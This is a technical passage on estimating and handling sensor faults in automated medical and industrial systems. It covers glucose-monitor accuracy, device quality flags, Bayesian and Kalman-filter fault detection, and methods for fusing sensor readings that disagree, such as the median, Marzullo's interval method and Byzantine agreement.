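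A single MARD figure also averages errors across glucose levels. For the Eversense 365, MARD was 7.2% when the sensor read above 250 mg/dL and 17.9% when it read below 54 mg/dL. The low range is where a false reading is most likely to make a pump suspend insulin, and where a true reading makes suspension most urgent.

In the low range, whether a glucose sensor reads too high or too low on average depends on how the data are sorted. In one study, the Eversense sensor's readings were on average 11 mg/dL too low when the sensor read below 54 mg/dL, but about 4 mg/dL too high when blood glucose was actually below 54. Many very low readings are low partly because of an error, and sorting by blood glucose doesn't select for those errors. A receiving system has only the reading, so it should use the 11 mg/dL figure.

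Alert rates are more useful to a system that acts at a threshold, and the rule requires them on the label. With the Eversense alert set at 55 mg/dL, 45.5% of alerts were false, and the sensor missed 23.1% of real lows. With the alert set at 70, 13.3% of alerts were false, and the sensor missed 8.6% of real lows. The FDA counts an alert as false if blood glucose stayed above the setting for 15 minutes before and after it. Some of the false alerts at 55 may therefore have occurred when blood glucose was actually 58, and reducing insulin would still have been sensible.

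### Quality flags in medicine and industry

A device can use a quality flag to warn the receiving system about an individual reading. In the IEEE 11073 standards for connecting medical devices, a measurement carries a 16-bit status field. The device can set bits in this field to mark a value as invalid, questionable or not available, or to show that calibration is in progress. Other bits identify test data, demonstration data, early estimates and validated data.

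A device can also send a code for a value beyond its scale. The chest patch that reported every breathing rate above 42 as 42 could have used one to show that the true rate was higher. The Eversense system similarly shows users "HI" above 400 mg/dL and "LO" below 40.

HL7's *Point-of-Care Device Implementation Guide*, a draft from a health-data standards organisation, treats a reading with no status bits set as a raw measurement that is okay but that nobody has reviewed or validated. When the guide converts these statuses into labels for electronic health records, it labels such a reading "RELIABLE", which is a positive claim about quality based only on the absence of a known problem.

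Receivers also have to read the right field. An older message format covered by the guide has a separate code for the result's status, but this code is the letter R for ordinary readings, questionable readings, test values and demonstration values. A program that checked only this code could treat a demonstration value as a patient's vital sign.

In industry, many controllers and sensors exchange data through a standard called OPC UA, in which each value has a status code. Two bits of the code give its severity. OPC Foundation's *StatusCode* defines the levels as follows:

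- Good means that the receiver may use the result.
- Uncertain means that the result might not be suitable for some purposes.
- Bad means that the receiver cannot use the result.

The standard reserves the fourth combination of the two bits for future use, and receivers are to treat it as bad. For device data, OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes* describes an "uncertain" value as one generated under sub-normal conditions.

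The standard largely leaves the receiver to make the hard choice of how to treat an uncertain value, and software makers then set defaults. According to Cognite's *Status codes*, the documentation for an industrial data platform, users may treat uncertain values as either good or bad, and the default is bad. The platform also assumes that a value is good if its status code is missing. This is convenient for old sensors that never sent a code, but a fault that strips the codes from the data would make every reading look good.

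Zero is also the numerical code for good in OPC UA. Beckhoff, which makes industrial controllers, explains that a programmer can change a value's status while the program is running by editing a variable that holds the status code. If the programmer creates that variable at zero and forgets to update it, the controller will always send "good".

### Self-validating sensors

Unlike a three-level flag, an uncertainty computed for each reading indicates how large the error might be. The IEEE 11073 standard for personal health devices has an optional accuracy attribute for this purpose. Self-validating sensors take the idea further. Engineers at Oxford University developed the concept for industrial instruments in the early 1990s.

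A self-validating sensor checks its own electronics and signal for known kinds of fault. It sends its best estimate of the measured quantity, an uncertainty for that estimate and a status. If it detects a fault it can correct for, it adjusts the value and widens the uncertainty. If it loses the signal, it can project a value from earlier measurements, and the status marks the value as a projection.

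Suppose the tank transmitter normally sends a level of 78% with an uncertainty of one percentage point. Deposits form on the sensing element, the transmitter detects that its signal has weakened, and it now sends 78% with an uncertainty of five points. The true level could be 83%, above the 80% at which the controller should close the valve. If the transmitter had only flagged the reading as "uncertain", the controller could not have told whether the reading might be off by one point or thirty.

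The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, argues that devices in autonomous systems should send their internal status and the reliability or uncertainty of their values along with the values. It describes a machine-readable language for this purpose from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE. Unlike a manual, this information lets the receiving system respond to the device's actual condition instead of always assuming the worst case.

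### Faults that the device does not detect

Flags and computed uncertainties reflect only the problems that a device's own checks detect, so a device with an undetected fault reports good quality. Zepben's *Validity*, part of a data model for power grids, makes this explicit by defining a value as good if "no abnormal condition" of the measuring function or the source "is detected".

Many harmful faults occur while the device's electronics are working normally. This can happen when a glucose sensor has a compression low, or when someone has moved a monitor to another patient. A level gauge that sticks mechanically may also have nothing wrong with its circuits or network connection.

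Self-validating sensors are better at detecting faults, but the uncertainty they report covers only the sources of error that the designer thought of. If the designer didn't account for a drug's effect on the sensor, it will report a narrow uncertainty around a value that the drug has pushed far too high. This could be worse than reporting no uncertainty, because the receiving system may give the reading extra weight.

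A flag marking a reading as bad is usually much stronger evidence than one marking it as good. If a device's checks detect 70 of every 100 faults, the other 30 still produce readings marked good. Makers rarely have to state this detection rate, although a receiving system would need it to judge how much to trust a reading marked good.

Even a correct warning may not reach the program that acts on the data. The OpenICE data recorder, for example, has no field for quality, so an application working from its records would receive questionable and sound readings in the same form.

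### What FDA asks makers to disclose

Whoever connects two devices needs to know more than the accuracy of the readings. FDA's *Design Considerations and Pre-market Submission Recommendations for Interoperable Medical Devices* (2017) recommends that makers include the following in a device's labelling, as appropriate to the purpose of the connection:

- the devices or software the connection is meant for, its expected users, and whether it is meant to control another device
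- specifications such as accuracy, update rate and frequency of response, and a list of the data exchanged
- a summary of how the maker tested the connection, including any representative device used in the tests
- the method of synchronising clocks
- the device's behaviour when faults occur, as far as users need it to use the connection correctly
- known limitations, warnings and recommended settings

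A designer who knows an oximeter's frequency of response can estimate how late a fall in oxygen will appear in its readings. FDA suggests that makers consider sending settings, configurations and software versions with the data. Sending the settings is more useful where staff can change the averaging time, because a manual cannot show which setting is in use.

The guidance is not binding, and "should" means only that FDA recommends something. The agency accepts that a maker cannot be responsible for every use outside the connection's purpose. It expects more evidence where the risk is higher. For a drug pump that changes its own settings based on data from an oximeter, a ventilator and a blood pressure monitor, it asks for complete test reports. For a blood pressure monitor that only lets users download old readings, a summary may be enough.

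Some of the most useful information goes to the regulator instead of the people who connect the devices. FDA asks makers to identify, in the risk analysis they submit for review, precautions that are necessary for safe use but that someone else, such as the system's installer, may have to take. Unless the maker repeats these precautions in the labelling, the designer of a receiving system may never learn that the sensor's safety case depends on them.

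## Estimating the probability that a source is faulty

A device with an undetected fault marks its readings as good, so the receiving system has to estimate for itself how likely the source is to be faulty. It starts with a prior probability, based on how common the fault is, and updates it to a posterior probability as evidence arrives.

### Bayes' rule for one reading

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. Let F stand for a faulty sensor, H for a healthy one and E for the evidence, here a low glucose reading. There are two ways to write the probability that a sensor is faulty and also reads low:

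$$P(F)\,P(E \mid F) = P(E)\,P(F \mid E)$$

Every low reading comes from either a faulty sensor or a healthy one, so P(E) is the sum of those two cases. Dividing by it gives the posterior probability of a fault:

$$P(F \mid E) = \frac{P(F)\,P(E \mid F)}{P(F)\,P(E \mid F) + P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}$$

Suppose 2% of sensors are faulty, a faulty sensor reads low 30% of the time, and a healthy one reads low 4% of the time. Out of 10,000 sensors, 200 are faulty and 60 of those read low. Of the 9,800 healthy sensors, 392 read low. So 60 of the 452 low readings, or about 13%, come from faulty sensors. A low reading makes a fault much more likely than the initial 2%, but the sensor is still far more likely to be healthy than faulty.

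Several pieces of evidence are easier to combine using odds, which are the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the sensor is faulty than if it is working, which here is 30/4, or 7.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 2/98 by 7.5 gives odds of 0.153, or a probability of about 13%, as before. If the glucose readings also fell implausibly fast, and this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds rise to 1.53 and the probability of a fault to about 60%.

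This multiplication is valid only if the second ratio still holds once the first piece of evidence is known. Real lows usually follow a fall in glucose, so with a healthy sensor, falls are more common before low readings than before readings in general. A designer who measured the second ratio over all readings would probably get a number that is too high to use here.

### Counting the same evidence twice

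After one low reading, a second and third in a row add very little evidence about whether the sensor is faulty. A stuck sensor will almost certainly give another low reading, but a healthy one probably will too, because the patient's glucose has had only five minutes to recover. Multiplying by 7.5 for each of the three readings would therefore overstate the probability of a fault, raising it from 2% to 90%.

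Suppose that after one low reading, the next is also low 98% of the time for a faulty sensor and 90% of the time for a healthy one. The second reading then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.09 and raises the probability of a fault from 13% to 14%. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* makes the general point that glucose monitors produce a time series rather than independent measurements.

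Software can make this mistake worse by collecting the same reading several times. *Fuzzy Fault Detection and Band-Conditioned Data Quality Assessment for Sensor Streams* (Gaitán-Guerrero, Martínez-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that fetched one patient's FreeStyle Libre 3 readings from the manufacturer's cloud every 60 seconds. A new reading appeared only about every five minutes, so most replies repeated the previous one. The program discarded replies with a timestamp it had already stored. It kept separate readings with the same value, because a long run of those can mean that the sensor is stuck.

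New observations may be useless if they only provide more of the same kind of evidence. *Fault-Aware MPC for Robotic Fleet Communications Scheduling* (Schreiber, Eddy and Kochenderfer, 2026) gives an example involving newly launched satellites. If a satellite doesn't answer, it may have a radio fault that can wait, or a failed deployment that will drain its batteries within 6 to 24 hours. Ordinary contact attempts always fail in both cases, so no number of failed attempts can change the relative probability of the two faults.

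Listening for the satellite's emergency beacon helps distinguish a radio fault from a failed deployment. In the model, the operator hears the beacon 80% of the time if the radio is faulty and 5% of the time if deployment failed, so hearing it once multiplies the odds of a radio fault relative to a failed deployment by 16. In simulations with 100 satellites and six ground stations, a scheduler that planned such tests recovered 59.8% of the satellites with lethal faults, while one that tracked only the probability that each satellite was alive recovered 9.0%. With 140 satellites and three stations, the figures were 24.1% and 3.0%. The simulated faults seem to have followed the scheduler's own fault model, so these gains may be larger than a real operator would get.

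For a glucose sensor, a fingerstick could serve the same purpose as the beacon, because it can distinguish a real low from a false one after several more sensor readings have not.

### Where the prior comes from

Schreiber and colleagues derive their priors from historical fault data or from failure analysis, a systematic list of the ways a system can fail. The maker of a receiving system may have neither for another company's sensor, but it can still use any available failure rates, the sensor's age and any recalls.

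A failure rate has to come with a period of time. Suppose that 2% of sensors fail permanently during 14 days of wear, at a constant rate. After a week, about 1% of sensors have failed, but a working sensor has only about a 0.006% chance of failing within the next hour. For a system that has just connected to a week-old sensor, the right prior is 1%. If the system confirmed with a fingerstick an hour ago that the sensor was working, 0.006% is closer to what it needs.

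Temporary faults need their own prior. In home recordings from more than 1,100 nights, an engineer marked about 3% of glucose readings as compression lows. The daytime figure is probably lower, since people mostly lie on their sensors while asleep.

The constant rate is also a simplification, because a sensor may be less reliable on its first day, or near the end of its life as the enzyme breaks down. A receiving system can account for this if it has the sensor's activation time. In the setup used by Gaitán-Guerrero and colleagues, the manufacturer's service supplied the activation time and serial number along with the readings.

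The serial number is useful because a recall can change the prior for one particular sensor. Suppose a sensor's number is on Abbott's list of potentially affected Libre 3 sensors, and this raises the prior from 2% to 10%. The same low reading as before then gives a 45% probability of a fault instead of 13%. The higher prior applies only to faults that make the sensor read too low. Abbott had earlier issued a correction for Libre 3 sensors that could read too high, so a receiving system should keep a separate prior for each direction of error.

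Recalls come too late to help with the first cases. Abbott's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION* says the company learned of the false lows from user reports. Until then, a receiving system that looked up the serial number would have found no fault listed. A sensor that isn't on a recall list should therefore not get a prior of zero, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it.

A somewhat wrong prior does less damage when strong evidence is available. In the satellite simulations, the scheduler with six ground stations began with a 90% probability that each satellite was healthy, although only 70% were. With weaker evidence, the prior matters a lot. If the prior in the glucose example had been 5% instead of 2%, the posterior after one low reading would have been about twice as high, at 28%.

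### Injuries per sensor in the Libre 3 recall

Estimating a prior for the Libre 3 fault from injuries requires injury and sensor counts from the same population. Abbott counted 57 severe events in the US, where there were 3 million sensors. Assuming that patients had worn half of those, the rate is one event per 26,000 sensors. Dividing the 860 serious injuries worldwide by the 3 million US sensors gives about one in 3,500, which is more than seven times higher but mixes two populations.

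This is still not a fault rate, because most faulty sensors probably don't cause a serious injury and people don't report every injury. The number of reports is roughly the number of faulty sensors, times the chance that a faulty sensor seriously injures someone, times the chance that somebody reports it. The last two are unknown, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Assumed chance of serious injury from a faulty sensor | Assumed chance of a report | Faulty sensors implied by 57 reports | Share of 1.5 million |
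|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 | 2,280 | 0.15% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 57,000 | 3.8% |

Both rows are guesses, and they differ by a factor of 25. The count of reports also changes over time. The Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT* dates the earlier worldwide total to 14 November 2025. A prior based on the worldwide count would have risen by 17% between then and 7 January, even if no more sensors had become faulty.

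Testing a random sample of sensors from the affected production line would give a better prior. In its announcement, Abbott mentions internal testing but does not give the share of sensors that failed.

### The innovation test

To judge how surprising a reading is, the receiving system needs to know roughly what the reading should have been. A common way to get this is a Kalman filter, an algorithm that maintains an estimate of a quantity together with the variance of that estimate. For each new reading, the filter does the following:

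1. It predicts the next value from a model, which for glucose might use the recent trend and the insulin already given. It also increases the variance, because the model is imperfect.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the reading. The difference is the innovation.
3. It adds the variance of the prediction to the variance of the sensor's error. The sum is the variance that the innovation should have if everything is working.
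4. It moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the reading. The less certain the prediction is compared with the sensor, the further the estimate moves.

The innovation test uses the numbers from the second and third steps. It divides the squared innovation by its expected variance, which gives the normalised squared innovation:

$$d^2 = \frac{(\text{reading} - \text{prediction})^2}{\text{variance of prediction} + \text{variance of sensor error}}$$

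If the sensor is healthy, the model is right and the errors are normally distributed, this quantity follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 6.6 only 1% of the time.

Suppose the filter predicts a glucose level of 120 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 12, and the sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 9. The innovation then has a standard deviation of √(144 + 81) = 15. If the sensor reads 80, the innovation is −40, and its square divided by its variance is 1,600/225 = 7.1, just above the limit. If the system accepts the reading, the filter's estimate drops to 94. If it rejects the reading, the estimate stays at 120, and the dosing algorithm may give more insulin. The right choice depends on how much harm would come from accepting a wrong reading or rejecting a correct one.

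A healthy sensor exceeds a 99% limit only 1% of the time, but this does not mean that a sensor exceeding it has a 99% chance of being faulty. That chance also depends on the prior probability of a fault and on how often a faulty sensor exceeds the limit. If a faulty sensor does so 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 20. With a prior of 2%, the probability of a fault is then 29%, so the sensor is probably healthy.

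The 1% limit also produces many false alarms. At 288 readings a day, a healthy sensor fails the test about 2.9 times a day on average. If the innovations are independent, only about one day in 18 passes without a false alarm. To reduce the rate to one false alarm in ten days, the designer would have to raise the limit from 6.6 to about 12.8. In the example, the reading would then have to differ from the prediction by 54 mg/dL, instead of 39, to fail the test.

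These rates assume that the designer has the variance right. If the standard deviation of the innovation is really 20 and the system uses 15, the 1% limit gives about 15 false alarms a day. A glucose system could easily underestimate the deviation this way, because a patient may eat without telling it.

False alarms can cause harm if the machine responds to them automatically. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports on a recall of some Tandem Mobi insulin pumps that detected blockages where there were none. The pumps then suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026. The fault was in the pump's own blockage detection, but a pump that suspended insulin whenever it flagged the glucose sensor as possibly faulty could cause the same kind of harm.

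The innovation test can also make the opposite error and miss slow drift. Suppose the filter in the example predicts that glucose will stay at its last estimate, while the sensor drifts down by 1 mg/dL with each reading. The filter follows the drift and trails it by less than 2 mg/dL, so the innovation stays far below the limit. After five hours, the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too low but has passed every test. Someone falsifying readings can avoid detection in the same way, by changing them gradually.

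### Hidden Markov models of faults

The innovation test checks one reading at a time, but many faults develop in a typical order. In a compression low, for example, the readings drop, stay low for a while and then recover. A hidden Markov model can represent this sequence. It assumes that the sensor is in one of a few states that the receiving system cannot observe directly, and that the next state depends only on the current one. At each step, the system uses the transition probabilities to predict the next state, then applies Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of all the states at once. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a robotics textbook, calls the general method the Bayes filter and groups the Kalman filter with the Bayes filter's approximate forms.

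Suppose a sensor can be nominal, degrading, faulted or recovering. In each five-minute step, a nominal sensor has a 1% chance of starting to degrade, a degrading one has a 30% chance of becoming faulted, a faulted one has a 10% chance of starting to recover, and a recovering one has a 40% chance of returning to nominal. The table shows this sensor's readings falling, staying low and then rising. Each number in brackets is the assumed probability of that pattern if the sensor is in that state. All the numbers are illustrative.

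| Pattern in the readings | Nominal | Degrading | Faulted | Recovering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities | 95% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Sudden fall | 57% (2%) | 35% (50%) | 7% (10%) | 0.5% (2%) |
| Low and steady | 15% (4%) | 17% (10%) | 68% (60%) | 0.7% (10%) |
| Sudden rise | 4% (2%) | 3% (2%) | 41% (5%) | 53% (60%) |

After the fall, the sensor is still more likely to be nominal than anything else. The steady low then makes a fault the most likely explanation, and the rise suggests the fault is ending.

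The model can also count the same evidence twice. A second steady low reading would raise the probability of the faulted state from 68% to 94%, even though the patient's glucose may really be low and steady. The model wrongly treats readings as independent given the sensor's state, when the true glucose level also persists between them. One solution is to include the glucose level in the hidden state, though this makes the model more complicated.

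In *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention*, Roy, Aggarwal and Yin (2026) tested a model with these four states on robot cameras affected by rain, fog, darkness and dirt. They calculated simple statistics for blur, illumination and blockage of the view, and gave each its own hidden Markov model. They used the highest of the models' fault probabilities as the fault probability for the whole frame.

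The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty frames a detector identifies and the share of healthy frames it passes. When they added artificial faults at known times, the models scored 0.85 to 0.89 and took 3 to 6 frames to respond. On real recordings in rain, the model for blocked views scored 0.95. No model reported a lasting fault on a recording without one.

Using the history of the signal improved balanced accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points over judging each frame separately. It also made the robot switch between image-recognition settings less often in fog, at night and with dirt on the lens, but more often in rain, because the model made the brief flicker of droplets look like lasting damage. A designer therefore has to match the model's timing to the duration of the fault. When the researchers trained the model on one recording and tested it on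 another, balanced accuracy fell from 0.73–0.95 to 0.65–0.90.

A detector with high balanced accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms. If a detector correctly classifies 95% of faulty frames and 95% of healthy ones, about 94% of its alarms would be correct in the rain recording, where 44.4% of frames had faults. Only about 27% would be correct in the fog recording, where 1.9% of frames had faults.

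Roy and colleagues also proposed that a camera fault could help predict when the robot's processor would be overloaded. Their method reduced missed deadlines by 1.1 to 9.4 percentage points when they scheduled overloads to coincide with faults. They then looked for this connection in eight real recordings, but none of their 24 tests showed it after correction and a repeat run. The fault-detection results don't depend on this connection, but they come from stored camera data on a single computer. For a glucose sensor that sends a reading every five minutes, a delay of 3 to 6 readings would be 15 to 30 minutes.

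### True value plus bias

Some faults can't be detected by any of these methods. If a reading is the true value plus a bias, a reading of 80 could mean a true value of 80 with no bias, 120 with a bias of −40, or 60 with a bias of +20. A longer series doesn't help if the bias is constant, because adding any amount to all the true values and subtracting it from the bias leaves every reading the same.

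Bayes' rule still gives an answer, but the answer depends on what the designer assumed. In the earlier example, the prediction was 120 with a standard deviation of 12, and the reading was 80 with a standard deviation of 9 for the sensor's random error. If the designer also allows for a bias with a standard deviation of 20, the calculation attributes most of the 40-point difference to bias and estimates the true glucose at 111. If the standard deviation of the bias is 5 instead, the calculation attributes most of the difference to a real fall and estimates 97. The reading is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which assumption is right.

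A system can detect a source's bias from that source's readings alone only if physics restricts how the true value changes. Consider a tank that drains by gravity through an outlet at the bottom. The level falls at a speed proportional to its square root. If the transmitter reads 64% when the true level is 49%, the reading will fall at only seven-eighths of the speed expected at 64%. The receiving system can measure this speed with the same transmitter, because a constant bias does not affect it. But if a pump empties the tank at a constant rate, the level falls at the same speed however full the tank is, so the speed can't be used to detect the bias.

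Physical limits on glucose changes rule out far fewer errors. Gaitán-Guerrero and colleagues treat a change of more than about 2 mg/dL per minute as suspicious. This rule can detect a large sudden jump, but it allows a change of 10 mg/dL between readings, and the drift that reached 60 mg/dL in five hours was only a tenth as fast. FDA's recall notice for the Libre 3 says that users should interpret readings from trends and several successive values. This helps with isolated errors, but a sensor that always reads 30 mg/dL too low shows the same trend as a correct one, so finding that error takes a fingerstick or another sensor.

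### Detection rates for glucose sensors

Researchers have measured how well programs can find compression lows, including a group at the University of Padova in *Unsupervised Retrospective Detection of Pressure Induced Failures in Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* (Idi, Manzoni and colleagues, 2024) and *Regularized Denoising Method for Retrospective Detection of Pressure Induced Artifacts* (Idi, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2025). Both studies used stored data, so their programs could also use the readings that came after each suspected fault.

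| Study | Data | Faults found | False alarms in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idi and colleagues (2024) | Simulated patients | 74% | 2 |
| | Real patients | 55% | 3 |
| Idi and colleagues (2025) | Simulated patients | 61.5% | 2.4 |
| | Real patients | 57.3% | 11.5 |

Of the eight methods compared in the 2024 study, the best was an isolation forest, which looks for data points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The simulated patients had between one and ten compression lows in ten days, about four on average. If a program finds 74% of these and gives two false alarms, about three in five of its alarms are correct. If real patients also average four, the program finds about two of them and gives three false alarms, so most of its alarms are wrong.

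On real patients, the 2025 method detected slightly more faults but gave almost four times as many false alarms. A small difference in detection rates is weak evidence of which method is better unless the false-alarm rates are similar.

Even the results on real patients are uncertain, because nobody knows for sure when a compression low occurred. In the 2024 study, 36 adults wore two Dexcom G6 sensors each. Three people inspected the recordings for rapid falls and recoveries in only one of the two sensors. The study counted only the cases they were most confident about, so some of the program's false alarms may have been real faults. The scoring was also fairly generous, since one alarm at any point during a compression low counted as a success and an alarm in the 45 minutes after it did not count as false. Dexcom supplied the data and part of the funding.

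An insulin pump has to detect the fault while it is happening, without knowing whether the readings will recover. One program designed for this used only the glucose readings and looked for falls too fast to be physiological. In the home recordings from more than 1,100 nights, it found 88% of the compression lows the engineer had marked, and adjusting its settings could reduce false detections to 1.7%. The developers tried 178 combinations of settings, so the 88% and the 1.7% may come from different combinations.

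A pump also has a record of the insulin it has given, which the sensor lacks. According to the 2024 study, programs that combine glucose, insulin and meal data find most compression lows with few false alarms. But the patient has to enter the meals by hand, and may forget or misjudge them.

Insulin data also help distinguish sensor faults from pump faults. If the tube that carries insulin into the body fails, glucose rises, and the readings look much like those from a sensor drifting upward. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* notes that many such failures don't trigger the pump's pressure alarm. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* describes a way to detect them by adding up how far the last hour's average glucose exceeds the last 24 hours' average, then comparing the total with the insulin given. This method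 relies on a working glucose sensor, so a pump that used it alone could mistake a sensor fault for a failed tube.

Gaitán-Guerrero and colleagues looked for other faults in their 14-month Libre 3 recording by scoring each reading for an implausible rate of change, a stuck value, a gap, rapid oscillation and closeness to the end of the sensor's range. The score for a stuck value begins to rise after four identical readings (20 minutes) and reaches its maximum at ten readings. On the worst day, the share of readings below the target range fell from 16% to 3% once the program discounted suspicious values.

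The program rated 112 of the 294 days it analysed (38%) as too unreliable to classify. The sensor was not necessarily faulty on all of those days. Missing data alone would have excluded 60 of them, and only ten of the 112 had readings for at least 70% of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that their rules miss compression lows and slow drift, because the readings remain plausible.

The study took no blood measurements, so its results don't show whether the readings its program rejected were wrong. This matters most at the bottom of the sensor's range. The program gives the lowest quality score to any reading of 39 mg/dL or less, which applied to 1,535 readings, or 2.6% of the total. Some of these may have been sensor faults, but dangerously low glucose would produce the same readings and the same score.

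## Combining sources that disagree

A system with several sources for the same quantity can compare their readings, which can expose faults that are undetectable from one source alone, such as a constant bias. The system still has to get one value from readings that disagree, and the best method depends on whether the disagreement comes from ordinary measurement error or from a fault.

### Weighting by stated accuracy

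For ordinary measurement error, the standard method is inverse-variance weighting. Each reading $x_i$ gets a weight of one divided by the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of that source's error:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2} \qquad\qquad \text{variance of } \hat{x} = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

If one thermometer has a standard deviation of 1 °C and another has 2 °C, the first gets 80% of the weight and the second 20%. The combined value has a standard deviation of 0.89 °C, slightly lower than the first thermometer's. A Kalman filter for a single quantity uses the same formula to combine its prediction with a new reading.

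Weighting each source by the inverse of its variance gives the weighted average with the smallest variance, provided the errors are independent, average zero and have the stated variances. If the errors are also normally distributed, no unbiased method has a smaller variance. A sensor fault breaks at least one of these conditions.

Suppose three temperature transmitters on a reactor, each with a stated standard deviation of 0.5 °C, read 80.0, 80.4 and 95.0 °C. They have the same stated accuracy, so they get equal weights and the combined estimate is the mean, 85.1 °C. This estimate is more than 4 °C from every reading, yet the formula gives it a standard deviation of only 0.29 °C, because the calculation uses the stated variances and not the differences between the readings.

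The system can check for this by adding up the squared distances of the readings from their mean and dividing by the stated variance. For three healthy transmitters, the result exceeds 9.2 only 1% of the time. Here it is 584, so something is almost certainly wrong.

A faulty source distorts the combined result more if it also overstates its accuracy. If the third transmitter reported a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, it would get 93% of the weight and raise the result to 93.9 °C.

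### The median and two-out-of-three voting

The median is the middle reading after sorting, which here is 80.4 °C. It would be the same if the third transmitter read 950 °C. If one of three sources is faulty, the median is either a healthy reading or a faulty one that lies between the two healthy readings, so it always stays within the range of the healthy readings. In general, the median tolerates f faulty sources out of 2f + 1, such as two out of five.

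This protection reduces accuracy somewhat when all the sensors are working. For three healthy sensors with normally distributed errors, the standard deviation of the median is about 16% larger than that of the mean. If two of the three are faulty in the same direction, the median is a faulty reading.

Many safety functions need only a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to shut down a reactor because its temperature has exceeded a limit of 90 °C. In two-out-of-three voting, the system compares each of three sensor readings with the limit and acts if at least two exceed it. This gives the same answer as comparing the median with the limit. One faulty sensor therefore can't cause a false shutdown by sticking at 95 °C or prevent a necessary one by sticking at 80 °C.

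A system with two sensors can't protect against both false alarms and missed shutdowns when one sensor fails. If either sensor can trigger the shutdown, a sensor stuck high causes a false alarm, and if both must agree, a sensor stuck low prevents a necessary shutdown. A three-sensor system has the same problem while one sensor is out for maintenance, so its designer has to decide whether to count the missing sensor as a vote for shutdown, a vote against it or no vote.

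### Marzullo's interval method

The median ignores the fact that some sources are more accurate than others. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, treats each reading as an interval that must contain the true value if the sensor is healthy. The designer chooses f, the largest number of faulty sensors to allow for among n. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, gives the procedure:

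1. Sort all the lower and upper ends of the intervals.
2. Go through them from the smallest, adding one to a count at each lower end and subtracting one at each upper end.
3. The first value at which the count reaches n − f is the lower end of the result.
4. Do the same from the largest value downwards to find the upper end.

If each transmitter in the example is accurate to within 0.5 °C, the intervals are 79.5–80.5, 79.9–80.9 and 94.5–95.5. With f = 1, the system looks for values in at least two intervals and gets 79.9–80.5. The third interval doesn't overlap this result, so the third transmitter must be faulty.

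The method works because at least n − f sensors are healthy, and all their intervals contain the true value. The true value is therefore in at least n − f intervals. The result runs from the smallest value that is in at least n − f intervals to the largest, so it contains the true value. Rushby checked this proof with a theorem-proving program.

The proof requires that a healthy sensor's error never exceed a set limit, but many manufacturers state only how often the error stays within a range. If each of three healthy sensors has an independent 95% chance that its interval contains the true value, two or more intervals will miss it about 0.7% of the time. In those cases the guarantee fails even though no sensor is faulty.

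The result also has to be narrow enough to use. A faulty sensor that reports 60–100 °C would stretch the result in the example to 79.5–80.9 °C, which is wider than either healthy interval. A fourth sensor prevents this, because when fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, the result is no wider than the widest healthy interval.

| Method and type of fault | Sources needed for one fault | Sources needed for two |
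|---|---|---|
| Any method, if the system can detect and remove every faulty source | 2 | 3 |
| Median or majority vote | 3 | 5 |
| Marzullo's method, if faulty intervals can't be too wide | 3 | 5 |
| Marzullo's method, if faulty intervals can have any width | 4 | 7 |

The first row shows the value of a reliable quality flag. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) tested the limit for undetected faults in simulations with ten sensors, of which one to seven were faulty. Marzullo's method and the related Brooks–Iyengar algorithm performed well when no more than a third of the sensors were faulty.

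Sudden jumps in Marzullo's result may also cause trouble for a controller. Suppose four sensors report 79.0–80.2, 79.5–83.0, 79.8–81.5 and 81.6–83.0 °C, and the system allows for one fault. The result is 79.8–80.2. If the last interval moves down by 0.2 °C, it overlaps the third, and the result widens to 79.8–81.5. Rushby warns that such a jump could pass through the control program to the equipment.

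He prefers a method by Schmid and Schossmaier which, to tolerate one fault, takes the second-largest lower end and the second-smallest upper end. In the example, it gives 79.8–81.5 both before and after the move. Its interval is sometimes wider than Marzullo's, but small changes in the readings change it only slightly. A controller that continuously adjusts a valve would probably benefit from this stability, while a program that only looks for faulty sensors can use Marzullo's narrower interval.

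### Receivers that must agree with one another

Voting can also fail when several receivers act on the same sources. Suppose one controller stops a pump at 90 °C and another closes a valve downstream of the pump at the same temperature. Two healthy sensors read 89.8 and 90.3 °C, while a faulty third sensor sends 80 to the first controller and 95 to the second. The first controller's median is 89.8, so the pump keeps running. The second controller's median is 90.3, so the valve closes. Both medians are reasonable estimates of the temperature, but because they fall on opposite sides of 90 °C, the pump now pushes against a closed valve.

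The controllers could tell each other what they received, but a controller can also be faulty. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, describes this as generals trying to agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are traitors. It proves that with unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. Coping with m traitors therefore takes at least 3m + 1 generals, or four for one traitor and seven for two.

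Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why three devices are too few when one of them may be faulty. Applied to the plant, suppose a source sends "80" to the first controller, and the second controller reports receiving "95" from the same source. Either the second controller is lying or the source sent different values, and the first controller can't tell which. If the second controller is lying, the first must use 80, because that is what a healthy source sent. Since it can't tell the two cases apart, it must use 80 in both. By the same reasoning, the second controller must use 95, so if the source is faulty, the two healthy controllers disagree.

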